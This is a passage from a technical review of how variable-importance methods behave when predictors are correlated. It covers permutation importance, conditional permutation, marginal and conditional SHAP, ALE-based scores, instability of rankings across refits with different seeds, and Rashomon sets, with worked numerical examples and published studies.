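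With 2,000 rows and no correlation, forests, neural networks and linear regressions all ranked the predictors correctly, including the tie between x1 and x5. At a correlation of 0.9, the forests and the networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, and often above x9, although its coefficient is larger. The linear regressions still ranked everything correctly. In the version published in 2021, *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*, Hooker, Mentch and Siyu Zhou report the same simulation with the same result. (Both versions give the number of repetitions as 50 in the text and 10 in a caption.)

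Extrapolation explains how a useless predictor can gain importance, but Hooker and Mentch think the way a forest averages outcomes also favors x1 and x2 here. Averaging within leaves flattens the forest's predictions near the edges of the data, which weakens the apparent effect of every predictor. Because x1 and x2 rise together, they act as one strong signal, so the trees split on them more often and flatten their effects less.

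More data helped only partly. In a second simulation, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8, tying them with x8. Their average rank should then be 4, counting from the least important. With few rows, even a modest correlation lifted them above x3, x4 and x5. A larger sample removed this effect when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, their average rank fell as the sample grew but stayed at 5 or above, even with 5,000 rows.

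In *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation*, Liang, Jemielita and colleagues (2024) repeated the original simulation with 1,000 data sets per setting and found the same inflation in forests. They also tried a version in which x1 has no effect. At correlations of 0.5 or higher, permutation importance in a forest ranked x1 too high and x2, which has a real effect, slightly too low.

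Hooker and Mentch's example with real data is less conclusive. They trained a forest to predict the logarithm of hourly bicycle rentals from 14 predictors, and compared permutation importance with a score computed by retraining the model after shuffling a column. Many predictors had similar ranks under both, but temperature looked important by permutation and quite unimportant after retraining. An analyst who used permutation importance to screen predictors might have kept temperature and dropped the year. But the data also include a "feels-like" temperature and the season, which are good substitutes for temperature when the model is retrained. The two scores could therefore disagree even if the original model predicted the shuffled rows perfectly, so the disagreement doesn't show that the forest extrapolated badly.

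### Credit for a predictor with no effect

A useless predictor can score above zero even when the model doesn't extrapolate badly, as in the earlier linear model with two cancelling terms. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, derive the size of this score when the true relationship and the model are both linear. Suppose the outcome is x2 + noise, and x1 has no effect but has a correlation of 0.9 with x2. With limited training data, the fitted model will be slightly wrong, for example 0.1·x1 + 0.9·x2.

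On real rows, this model misses the true function by 0.1·(x2 − x1). The squared difference between x1 and x2 averages 0.2, so the miss adds only 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 to the squared error. After x1 is shuffled, the squared difference averages 2 and the miss adds 0.02. The permutation importance of x1 is therefore 0.018. For two predictors with variance 1, the general formula is

score of x1 = 2 × fitted coefficient of x1 × correlation × (true − fitted coefficient of x2)

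If the fit errs in the other direction, with −0.1·x1 + 1.1·x2, two factors change sign, so the score is again 0.018. Opposite errors in different training sets therefore don't cancel when the scores are averaged. If the predictors were independent, the score would be zero, because shuffling x1 would not change its distance from x2 on average.

A larger test set doesn't help either, since it only makes the estimate of 0.018 more precise and makes it look more significant. A larger training set does reduce the error in the coefficients, but a correlation of 0.9 makes each coefficient's standard error 2.3 times what it would be if the predictors were independent. Conditional permutation avoids the problem because the permuted values of x1 stay as closely related to x2 as the original values were.

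Chamma and colleagues compared ordinary shuffling with conditional permutation, using deep neural networks on 300 rows and 100 predictors in ten correlated blocks. Only five predictors affected the outcome. The researchers set the tests to mark at most 5% of the useless predictors as significant. As the correlation within blocks rose to 0.8, ordinary shuffling exceeded that limit, while conditional permutation kept to it. Yet the two methods were almost equally good at ranking the real predictors above the useless ones.

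Chamma and colleagues then compared the methods on 8,357 volunteers from the UK Biobank, a large health study. Ordinary shuffling marked 66 brain measurements as important for predicting age, but conditional permutation did not mark 16 of those as important. They take this as evidence of spurious findings, but acknowledge that nobody knows the right answer for these data. Some of the 16 may reflect ageing but carry information that other brain measurements also provide.

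### Scores that shrink towards zero

Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional permutation or retraining to avoid extrapolation. In their simulation with ten predictors, these alternatives largely agreed, and all of them ranked x1 and x2 lower when the two were correlated, even though the coefficients had not changed.

For a model f = x1 + x2, where both predictors have variance 1, the formulas for linear models give the exact score of x1. The knockoff column is for a method that Liang and colleagues tested. Knockoffs are artificial predictors that an algorithm generates without using the outcome. They have the same correlations with one another as the real predictors do, and each resembles its original as little as possible. A predictor's score is the rise in error when its knockoff replaces it.

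| Correlation of x1 and x2 | Permutation | Knockoff | Conditional permutation | Drop-and-refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1.20 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

By conditional permutation or refitting, an independent predictor with half their coefficient outranks x1 and x2 once their correlation passes 0.87.

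The knockoff score stays level up to a correlation of 0.5 and then drops, as Liang and colleagues observed with linear models. They prove that for two predictors with correlation ρ, a predictor and its knockoff are uncorrelated if ρ is at most 0.5 and have a correlation of 2ρ − 1 above that. At ρ = 0.9 the correlation is 0.8, so replacing x1 with its knockoff changes little. They call this a failure of the construction, but no construction could avoid it entirely, because any variable that correlates at 0.9 with x2, as x1 does, has to resemble x1.

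The scores can be zero even when the predictors are uncorrelated. Du and colleagues consider a predictor x2 that is symmetric around zero and a predictor x1 that is its square. The two are uncorrelated, but x2 determines x1. If the outcome is x1 plus noise, dropping x1 doesn't worsen predictions because a flexible model can square x2, and dropping x2 doesn't worsen them because the outcome depends only on x1. Both predictors score zero, so deleting every column with a score of zero would remove the whole signal.

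Explained-variance scores have a similar weakness when predictors are negatively correlated. If f = x1 + x2 and the correlation is −0.9, the two predictors nearly cancel and the prediction has a variance of only 0.2. Each predictor's Shapley share is 0.1, compared with 1 if they were independent. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* warns that such scores mislead if someone can later control x1 and x2 separately, because a unit change in either still moves the prediction by one unit.

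Conditional permutation doesn't always eliminate extrapolation. In the version for forests, the analyst divides the rows into groups with similar values of the other predictors and shuffles within each group. With many correlated predictors, each group has to cover a wide range of values to contain enough rows, so shuffling within it again creates unrealistic combinations of values.

### True to the model or true to the data

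The choice between marginal and conditional scores has led to a long dispute, mostly about SHAP. The difference between the scores is easiest to see in a model that ignores one of its columns. Let f = x1, and let x2 be an unused column that correlates with x1 at 0.9. Under marginal filling-in, x2 has a SHAP value of zero in every row. Conditional filling-in uses the expected value of x1 given x2, which is 0.9·x2, so x2 gets half of that, 0.45·x2, and x1 gets the rest of the prediction. Averaging the squared values over all rows gives 0.39 for x1 and 0.20 for x2, so the ignored column gets about half as much importance as the only one the model uses.

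In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) described marginal scores as true to the model and conditional scores as true to the data. They concluded that the choice between them depends on the purpose. Marginal scores worked better in their credit risk example, while conditional scores worked better in their biological discovery example.

In *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020) use a causal argument to defend scores that describe the model. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the world. To find the effect of one input, an analyst should therefore set it to a value and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, which is marginal filling-in. Changing x2 doesn't change the output of f = x1, so x2 should get no credit. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*,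 Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) also object that conditional scores credit predictors that don't appear in the function. This matters in practice to a rejected loan applicant, who would waste effort improving x2 if a score credited it.

Marginal scores, however, depend on rows that don't occur, which is why they change with w in the thermometer data. These changes don't matter to someone who cares only about how a model treats real cases. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) raise both objections in *Problems with Shapley-Value-Based Explanations as Feature Importance Measures*, and doubt that either version gives people the explanation they want.

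The argument for scores that describe the data rather than the model is strongest in research that uses the model only as a tool. Suppose the expression levels of a group of genes rise and fall together, and a sparse model keeps only one of those genes. A marginal score credits that gene alone, although a model fitted to a new sample of patients might keep a different one. A conditional score spreads the credit over the group, which shows the biologist that the whole group deserves attention.

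The drawback of this spreading is that a predictor's score depends on which unused columns are in the table. When x1 is the only column, its average squared SHAP value is 1. Adding x2 reduces it to 0.39, although the model ignores x2 and makes the same predictions. A biologist who wants to know which genes correlate with the disease can also compute those correlations without a model.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that a score can be faithful to the data without giving a predictor credit for its correlation with others. Their minimal requirement is that a predictor scores zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other predictors provide. They exclude copies by assuming that no predictor is an exact function of the others. They do allow correlation to lower a score. For example, floor area and number of rooms carry overlapping information about house prices,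 and someone interested in what each contributes uniquely may want both to score lower.

So a column that the model ignores should get no credit if the question is what the fitted model relies on. It should also get none if the question is what a good model would need, provided that the columns the model uses are enough for the best prediction. Crediting it makes sense if the goal is to find all the places where a signal shows up in the data. A report of conditional SHAP values should therefore state that a high score may belong to a predictor that the model never uses.

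### Scores from small changes

Three proposals from 2025 try to keep the importance of correlated predictors from dropping sharply while avoiding impossible rows. One of them, *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, defines a predictor's main effect as the variance of its ALE curve over the data. The curve is computed by moving each row's value only within a narrow interval. In a linear model, the main effect is the squared coefficient times the predictor's variance, whatever the correlations. For f = x1 + x2 with a correlation of 0.9, each predictor scores 1, the same as if they were independent.

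The main effect is zero for the reversing drug model, whose ALE curve is flat. A second score, the total effect, keeps the responses of different rows apart:

1. Compute each row's difference in prediction across its interval, as for an ALE curve, using intervals that contain equal numbers of rows.
2. Instead of averaging the differences within each interval, sort them. Join the smallest ones end to end across the intervals to form one curve, the second smallest to form another, and so on.
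3. Shift the curves so that they all cross zero at the same point near the middle of the range, and take the variance of their heights over all curves and rows.

In the reversing model, half of these curves rise with slope 1 and half fall with slope −1, so the total effect of the dose is 1. In an additive model all the curves coincide, so the two scores are equal.

Sorting the differences by size inflates the variance when a model's predictions are jagged, as they are in forests and boosted trees. The lowest curve combines the accidental dips from every interval, and the highest combines the accidental jumps. A variant of the method joins differences from rows with similar values of the other predictors, so dips and jumps tend to cancel along each curve.

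The method assumes that the model is reliable over distances as short as one interval. The stronger the correlation, the shorter the intervals have to be. At a correlation of 0.9, the part of x1 that x2 doesn't determine has a standard deviation of 0.44. At 0.999 it is 0.045, about the width of the central intervals when x1 is divided into 50, so moving a row to the ends of its interval can take it outside the data. For exact copies, any movement does. The scores in the thermometer data are w², (2 − w)² and 1, and they can depend on the seed, as permutation importance does. In the paper's tests, the method's rankings agreed closely with permutation and Shapley rankings when the models extrapolated well, and took much less computation. When the models didn't extrapolate well, the method's rankings were closer to the known answer than the other two.

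### Scores through independent coordinates

Du and colleagues' disentangled importance aims to describe the data rather than the model. It first transforms the correlated predictors into independent hidden coordinates, then scores each coordinate by conditional permutation. This doesn't shrink the scores, because independent coordinates can't replace one another. Each original predictor's score is then the sum of the hidden coordinates' scores, each multiplied by the square of how strongly the predictor responds to that coordinate.

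Take the outcome x1 + noise, with x2 again correlated at 0.9 and without effect. For normal distributions, the usual translation writes the predictors as

x1 = 0.847·z1 + 0.531·z2

x2 = 0.531·z1 + 0.847·z2

where z1 and z2 are independent with variance 1. The outcome depends on x1, so z1 scores 0.847² = 0.72 and z2 scores 0.531² = 0.28. Passing these back gives x1 a score of 0.72 × 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.60, and x2 a score of 0.28 × 0.72 + 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.40. The sum is 1, the variance that the predictors explain. In this example the scores equal the Shapley shares of explained variance.

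| Score when the outcome is x1 + noise, correlation 0.9 | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.38 | 0 |
| Drop-and-refit | 0.19 | 0 |
| Marginal SHAP, mean square | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP, mean square | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Accumulated local effects | 1 | 0 |
| Disentangled importance | 0.60 | 0.40 |

All the entries are for the best possible model, f = x1. With a fitted forest, x2 could also have a permutation score above zero.

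The score of 0.40 for x2 is intentional, because Du and colleagues want a predictor that carries the signal to score above zero even if another predictor makes it redundant. They warn against using the scores to decide which predictors to keep. A researcher could use the scores to learn which genes reflect a disease process, but should not use them to choose which laboratory tests to pay for.

The scores also depend on the translation, because more than one set of independent coordinates is possible. Du and colleagues choose the translation by optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with the least total movement. The analyst has to choose how to measure movement, what distribution the hidden coordinates have and how much to smooth, and different choices define different scores. The choice matters a great deal for copies. In one case that Du and colleagues work out, two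 copies share a single hidden coordinate, and each receives all of the signal's variance. By that rule, the copies in the thermometer data would score 4 each. With squared distance as the measure of movement, which is their default, normal distributions and almost no smoothing, the copies spread over two coordinates and score 2 each. In both cases x3 scores 1.

### Reweighting the training rows

Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, change how the model is trained instead of how importance is scored. In their opening example, the outcome is x1 + x2 + noise, and three other predictors have no effect. The correlation between x1 and x2 is 0.5, and all other correlations between predictors are 0.8. In forests trained on 1,000 rows, the three useless predictors had higher average split-gain importance over 1,000 runs than the two real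 ones.

The cause is in the data, before any tree is grown. The noise has variance 1, so the outcome has variance 4 and standard deviation 2. The outcome's correlation with x1 is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and its correlation with each useless predictor is (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.80. A useless predictor makes a better first split than either real one because it is correlated with both. Importance scores are computed after the forest has chosen its splits, so they cannot undo them.

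The remedy borrows from causal inference, where researchers reweight patients to make treated and untreated groups comparable. For a target predictor, each row gets the weight

weight = probability of the target's value ÷ probability of that value given the row's other predictors

Rows with unusual combinations of predictor values get large weights, and in the weighted data the target predictor is independent of the others. Fröhlich and colleagues use an example with two yes-or-no predictors, x1 and x2, that agree in 80% of the rows. Each value is equally common, and the outcome equals x1. In the raw data, the average outcome is 0.8 when x2 = 1 and 0.2 when x2 = 0, so x2 looks useful. With x2 as the target, rows where the two agree get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and rows where they disagree get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. All four combinations now have the same total weight, so the average outcome is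 0.5 for both values of x2, and x2 no longer looks useful.

In a forest, the algorithm computes such weights at every node, separately for each predictor it considers, and uses that predictor's weights to evaluate its possible splits. In a neural network, it picks a predictor for each minibatch, favouring those that currently matter most, and weights the rows to separate that predictor from the others.

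The weights make the data less informative because a few rows get large weights. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example it is 64% of the actual number of rows. If the two predictors matched in 98% of the rows, it would be only 8%. Fröhlich and colleagues let the analyst set a minimum and cap the largest weights to meet it. Lowering the minimum separates the predictors better but leaves the model less data to learn from. In their simulations with ten predictors, two of them real, a lower minimum made the scores much better at picking out the real ones but slightly reduced accuracy.

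The method needs a good estimate of how likely each predictor's value is given the other predictors, and it needs rows in which the predictors differ. If x1 and x2 agreed in every row, the method would have no rows to give extra weight to. It would give each predictor a weight of 0.5 in every row, and each would keep its full apparent effect. The method also produces a new model, so it can't explain one that a bank or hospital already uses.

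## Testing a ranking by refitting with other random seeds

Training the same model again with other seeds is a direct way to find out which parts of the ranking come from the data and which come from random choices in training. The scores from a single fitted model cannot separate the two.

### The procedure

1. Fix the training rows, the test rows and every setting of the algorithm.
2. Train the model M times, changing only the random seed.
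3. Compare the test errors. A refit that predicts clearly worse than the others may rank the predictors differently for that reason alone, so leave it out.
4. Score every remaining model by the same method on the same test rows.
5. For each pair of predictors, count how many models put one above the other. The flip rate is the smaller count divided by the number of models.

A flip rate of 0 means that all the models agree on the order of the two predictors, and 50% means that they split evenly. Some authors instead report the share of pairs of models that disagree. If the flip rate is p, that share is about 2p(1 − p), so a flip rate of 10% means that about 18% of pairs of models disagree.

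In the thermometer data, suppose that four refits by gradient descent end at these values of w:

| Refit | w | Test error | Permutation importance of x1, x2, x3 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 3.92, 0.72, 2 | x1, x3, x2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.28, 2.88, 2 | x2, x3, x1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1 | 2.42, 1.62, 2 | x1, x3, x2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.98, 3.38, 2 | x2, x3, x1 |

All three pairs have a flip rate of 50%, including the two that contain x3. x3 has no copy and its score never changes, but the copies' scores move past it in opposite directions. A high flip rate therefore doesn't show that two predictors share information.

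Five refits are enough to detect most pairs of predictors in which either is equally likely to rank higher, since all five would give the same order only one time in sixteen. They are too few for pairs whose order reverses less often. If one refit in five reverses a pair, five refits will show no reversal about a third of the time, and twenty will show none about 1% of the time.

A flip rate of zero can also mean that training involved no randomness for the seed to control. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models without random sampling of rows or columns, and all 50 gave identical rankings. R's least-squares function would also pass the test on the thermometer data, although the w = 2 it returns depends only on which copy comes first in the file. In such cases the analyst can reorder the columns or train each model on a random 80% of the rows. Sampling the rows is a broader test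 because it also tests whether the ranking would hold on a somewhat different data set.

### Training, test rows and the explanation method

A ranking can change even when the model doesn't, because scores depend on which rows are in the test sample and many explanation methods use random numbers. Permutation importance shuffles a column at random, and most SHAP software fills in missing inputs from a random selection of background rows. An analyst can separate these sources of variation by changing one at a time. Scoring the same model on many random resamples of the test rows measures the effect of the test sample. The noise of the explanation method can be measured by rerunning it on the same model and rows.

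Caraker and colleagues studied a breast tumour data set with 569 cases and 30 predictors, or 435 pairs of predictors. They called a pair unstable if the two predictors' order in the ranking flipped more than 10% of the time among 50 XGBoost models. When each seed also drew a new split into training and test rows, 162 pairs (37%) were unstable. When all the models shared one split, 102 (23%) were. They attribute the difference to the test rows, but a new split also changes the training rows, so some of the difference probably comes from training on different patients.

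The researchers then tested the explanation method on the same data by computing SHAP values for one fixed neural network 20 times, with different background rows each time. With 50 background rows, 11% of the pairs were unstable, and this fell to 4% with 200 rows. Across 20 separately trained networks, 87% of the pairs were unstable, so most of the instability came from training.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used separate seeds for the model and for the explanation method, and found that which one affected the explanations more depended on the data. Changing the model usually had the larger effect on two data sets with fewer than 1,000 rows, while changing the background rows did on two with about 45,000. On one of the larger sets, which covered credit risk, they repeatedly explained the same predictions of the same neural network, with 100 random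 background rows each time. The top predictor differed in 43% of the comparisons between runs. Hwang and colleagues looked at single predictions, whereas Caraker and colleagues averaged over many, which cancels much of the sampling noise but doesn't help a customer who receives a list of reasons for one decision.

These changes barely affected the usual measure of distance between two sets of SHAP values, because tiny movements can reorder predictors whose values are nearly equal. Replacing the random background with a few cluster centres made the results much more repeatable. However, the top three predictors then often differed from those obtained with all the training rows as background, because the cluster centres define a different set of SHAP values.

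The stability of a ranking also depends on the score. In the tumour data, 91% of the pairs were unstable with permutation importance and 41% with SHAP, by the same criterion. Some of that gap may be noise from the shuffling, which more shuffles would reduce. In *Local MDI+*, Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025) trained five forests with different seeds on each of twelve data sets and compared the top predictors for each row. Their own score, which fits a regression to the splits of the trees, generally gave more consistent lists than SHAP for the same forests.

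### Why no ranking can have all three properties

Refitting often leaves an analyst with several models that predict equally well and rank the predictors differently. Caraker and colleagues prove that no single ranking can then do everything a reader might want. They consider three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts j above k whenever the model's score for j is higher.
- It is stable if it stays the same whichever of the models one is explaining.
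- It is complete if it puts one predictor above the other in every pair.

The theorem assumes that, for some pair of predictors j and k, one good model f gives j the higher score and another good model g gives k the higher score. Then no ranking can be all three of faithful to every good model, stable, and complete.

To prove it, suppose such a ranking exists. Because it is complete, it puts either j above k or k above j. If it puts j above k, it must do so for g as well, because it is stable. But g gives k the higher score, so a ranking faithful to g must put k above j, a contradiction. If the ranking puts k above j, the same argument applied to f gives a contradiction.

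The proof is short because it assumes that the two models disagree. It doesn't depend on correlation, so it holds for any two models that do. For exact copies, we can construct such a pair from any model that gives x1 and x2 different scores. Swapping the roles of the two columns produces a second model that makes the same predictions on every row but has the two scores exchanged. In the thermometer data, this swap turns w into 2 − w. Training may not produce both models, however. Ridge regression always gives w = 1 when the columns have the same scale, so all its refits agree and the copies tie.

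The paper claims that no ranking can have the three properties when predictors are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. That is too broad for predictors that are merely correlated, because in the paper's own experiments correlation alone didn't make rankings flip in practice. In the tumour data, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and almost equal importance, and their order flipped 48% of the time. Mean area and mean number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but quite different importance, and their order flipped 2% of the time. In data on 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and the length of the credit history have a correlation of 0.86, yet no correlated pair was unstable. The order flips only when two predictors are close in importance and interchangeable enough for training to favour either.

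When two predictors swap places between refits, no ranking of them can be stable, complete and faithful to every model. Reporting each model's own ranking gives up stability, because the order changes with the seed. Leaving the pair unordered gives up completeness, and using one order for all the models gives up faithfulness to those that rank the pair the other way.

### How common unstable rankings are

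Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public data sets. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each, with random samples of 80% of the rows and columns, and ranked the predictors by mean absolute SHAP value on a fixed set of up to 500 rows. They called a data set unstable if at least three of the 20 models (a flip rate above 10%) reversed the order of any one pair of predictors with a correlation above 0.5. By that standard, 52 of the 77 (68%) were unstable.

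A single pair of predictors is enough for a data set to meet this criterion, even if both rank near the bottom. The paper's introduction states that the most important predictor changes in 68% of the data sets, but the survey didn't test that. Data sets with more predictors also have more pairs that might meet the criterion. Of the data sets with fewer than 20 predictors, 35% were unstable, compared with 93% of those with 20 or more.

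The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 refits detect a pair whose true flip rate is 10% only about a third of the time. But chance can also cause a stable pair to be counted as unstable. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% will reach the threshold of three reversals in 20 refits about 7.5% of the time. If a data set has 20 such pairs and they behave independently, at least one will reach it 79% of the time. The survey therefore shows that reversals somewhere in the ranking are common in boosted models, but 68% could be too high or too low.

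In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) used 47 predictors to predict whether a shipment of medical supplies would travel by air. They refitted each kind of model 20 times and ranked the predictors by SHAP each time. Logistic regression had the most stable full ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 between refits, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for forests and boosted trees. The trees did better on the top five predictors. The overlap between two top-five lists was scored as the number of predictors they share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 0.80 for boosted trees, 0.76 for forests and 0.38 for one of the neural networks. Two lists that share four predictors score 0.67, and two that share three score 0.43.

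Each refit in the freight study also used a new split of the data, so these figures combine all three sources of change. Balfaqih and Arief also found that different kinds of model often disagreed about the top five, and presented this as a case of similarly accurate models giving different explanations. The third step of the procedure matters here because the forests were slightly but consistently more accurate, at 86.8% compared with 83.3% to 85.0% for the neural and linear models. The more accurate models relied more on weight, quantity and price and less on the destination, so some of the disagreement may come from the less accurate models missing part of the pattern.

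Rankings were much steadier in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026). Tsai, Chen and colleagues trained models on matches from five top European leagues to predict the goal difference from 17 event counts, such as passes and saves. Across five seeds, the SHAP rankings had an average correlation of 0.990 for forests and 0.909 for neural networks. The top two predictors can still swap places when correlations are this high, because exchanging the first and second of 17 predictors lowers the correlation only to 0.998.

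Tsai and colleagues then used the same models to rank the predictors for 17 matches played by a university team. The correlation between the forests' rankings was still 0.988, but the correlation between the neural networks' rankings fell to 0.231. Tsai and colleagues interpret the drop as a possible sign that university football has no settled hierarchy of what matters. But the networks had not been trained on university matches, so the drop may only show that they extrapolate differently, as the networks of Hooker and Mentch did. The forests' agreement doesn't make their ranking reliable either. On the university matches, their SHAP rankings had a correlation of only 0.42 with a second score, which measures how the prediction responds to a change in one predictor, compared with 0.93 on the league matches.

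### The range over all good models

Refitting finds only the models that a particular training procedure reaches. Model class reliance, which Fisher, Rudin and Dominici applied to COMPAS, instead gives the lowest and highest importance of a predictor over the whole Rashomon set, which contains every model in the class whose error exceeds the benchmark's by at most a margin ε.

Fisher and colleagues usually express importance as the error after shuffling divided by the original error, but the difference between the two errors also works. If even the highest importance in the range is low, every good model in the class relies little on the predictor.

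In the thermometer data, the models with w between 0 and 2 all predict equally well, so they belong to the Rashomon set even when ε is 0. As w increases from 0 to 2, the importance of x1, which is 2w², rises from 0 to 8, while that of x2 falls from 8 to 0. The importance of x3 is always 2.

A positive margin widens the ranges. If the three coefficients are any non-negative numbers b1, b2 and b3, the error is 1 + (2 − b1 − b2)² + (1 − b3)². Shuffling x1 raises it by 2·b1·(2 − b2), and shuffling x3 raises it by 2·b3. With ε = 0.04, b3 can lie anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2, and b1 can reach 2.2 if b2 is 0.

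| Predictor | Range with ε = 0 | Range with ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8.8 |
| x2 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8.8 |
| x3 | 2 to 2 | 1.6 to 2.4 |

The table shows that every good model needs x3, and that a good model can do without x1 or without x2. It doesn't show that a good model can do without both. The two zeros belong to different models, since x1 scores 0 only when w = 0, and x2 then scores 8. Plotting each model's full set of scores as one point would show this. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) calls the collection of these sets of scores a variable importance cloud, but plots each predictor's scores separately, which would not show this. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) lists ranges, clouds and full distributions as ways to summarise importance over a Rashomon set.

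The ranges also depend on the class of models. If the coefficients could be negative, w = 50 would qualify, and x1 would score 5,000. The margin also has to be small enough to exclude poor models. On one task in *CASHomon Sets*, a Rashomon set of decision trees included models that predicted worse than a constant, and some predictors had negative importance in them.

Refitting with other seeds usually covers only part of the range of importance scores found among equally good models. In the simple gradient descent model of the thermometer data, PyTorch's default starting weights lead only to values of w between 0.42 and 1.58, so the importance of x1 stays between 0.36 and 5.0. An analyst who saw only these refits would conclude that every good model relies on x1 at least a little, although a model with w = 0 predicts just as well.

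Finding the exact range is hard for complicated models, and Fisher and colleagues left it as an open problem for neural networks. It is easier for models small enough for a computer to list. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) saves the 1,000 best logistic regressions it finds that use only a few predictors, and plots the range of each predictor's importance across them. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares rankings from the single best tree with rankings from the best 10,000, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was 0.71 on diabetes data and −0.22 on bank data, where the best tree reversed more pairs than it preserved. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised tau to 0.89 on the diabetes data and 0.64 on the bank data.

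### Averaging over refitted models

Someone who needs a single list instead of a range can average each predictor's SHAP importance over many independently trained models, as Caraker and colleagues recommend. The arbitrary choices of single models then tend to cancel out. In their paper on first-mover bias, they measure stability as the agreement between rankings from repeated runs of the whole procedure, where 1 is perfect. On the tumour data, stability was 0.376 when they explained only the best model, 0.862 when they averaged over plain refits with other seeds, and 0.925 when they averaged over a varied selection of models. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging raised stability much less, from 0.958 to about 0.977.

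The number of refits needed depends on how close two predictors are. Let Δ be the average gap between their scores and σ the standard deviation of that gap from one model to the next. The average over M models has a standard deviation of σ/√M, so if the gaps are roughly normal, the chance of the wrong order is below 5% when

M ≥ 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

For the perimeter and area of the tumour cells, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so ranking them reliably requires about 120 models. The paper reports that the flip rate for this pair fell from 45% with one model to 30% with averages of 25 and zero with averages of 50. There were only 50 models, however, so every average of 50 was identical. The paper's formula implies that a new set of 50 would sometimes reverse the pair.

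If two predictors are truly equivalent, Δ is zero and no number of refits will establish which ranks higher. Their averages will still differ slightly in any finite set of models, so the analyst needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues divide the gap between the averages by its standard error, σ/√M, and treat the pair as tied if the absolute value of the result is below 1.96. A tie means only that the analyst could not distinguish the two predictors with M models, but might with more.

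The main objection to averaging importance scores is that the averages may not match any model. In the four refits of the thermometer data above, x1 and x2 each have an average importance of 2.15, and x3 has 2. The averages rank both copies above x3, although each of the four models ranks x3 between them. No other value of w would produce these scores either, because x1 scores 2.15 only when w is 1.037, and x2 then scores 1.86.

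*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2025) shows that refits can disagree about which predictors matter most. Bensmail rebuilt a published method for finding genes that indicate a disease and refitted it on 20 resamples of the patients. Averaging the explanations gave a list of 50 genes. Even the closest refit had only 23 of them in its own top 50, and none was in the top 50 of all 20. The refits changed the training patients as well as the seed, so the disagreement may be larger than changing the seed alone would cause.

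The average also depends on which models go into it. In a second experiment, Bensmail trained logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, with penalties ranging from strong to weak. Accuracy differed by only 0.21 percentage points between the strongest and weakest penalties, but the top genes differed considerably. One gene ranked in the top 50 in 73 of 100 splits of the data when the penalty was strong, and in none when it was weak. When she simulated 50 analysts who averaged over a conventional set of penalties, the gene appeared in none of their reports. An averaged ranking should therefore come with a description of the models that were averaged. An alternative, which Bensmail credits to Laberge and colleagues, is to report only the comparisons on which all the good models agree and leave the other pairs unordered.

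Caraker and colleagues reply to the objection by distinguishing between explaining one model and explaining what a training method generally produces. A biologist who could have ended up with any of the refits has little reason to care about the order in one of them, so an average with ties is a reasonable summary. But a bank that has refused a loan should explain the model it used. In a simulation with 25 credit models, 43% of the refused applicants had a different main reason for refusal depending on which model the bank consulted. Averaging gives each of these applicants one stable reason, but it must differ from at least one model's main reason, possibly that of the model that refused them. The bank can add that another model of the same quality might have given a different reason.

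The bank could also use the average of the 25 models to make its decisions. SHAP values add up across models, so if the background rows are the same, averaging the signed values of the 25 models gives exactly the SHAP values of the model that averages their outputs. Permutation importance scores can't be averaged this way. Averaging the predictions of the four thermometer models gives a model with w = 1, in which all three predictors score 2, but averaging the four models' scores gives 2.15, 2.15 and 2. A bank that uses an averaged model should therefore compute permutation importance directly on that model.

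## Finding redundant predictors and scoring them as a group

Two predictors that swap ranks from one refit to the next may carry the same information, or they may only be close in importance. To find out, an analyst has to examine the columns themselves, preferably before deleting anything. Redundancy makes it risky to follow Parr and colleagues' suggestion of deleting every predictor that scores below an added column of random numbers. Altmann, in *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, simulated an outcome that was the sum of four predictors plus a little noise, where two of the predictors had a correlation of 0.99. In a support vector machine, the drop-and-refit scores of these two were about as low as that of a useless fifth column. Deleting both would have removed two thirds of the variance that the predictors explain.

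### Three checks, from cheap to thorough

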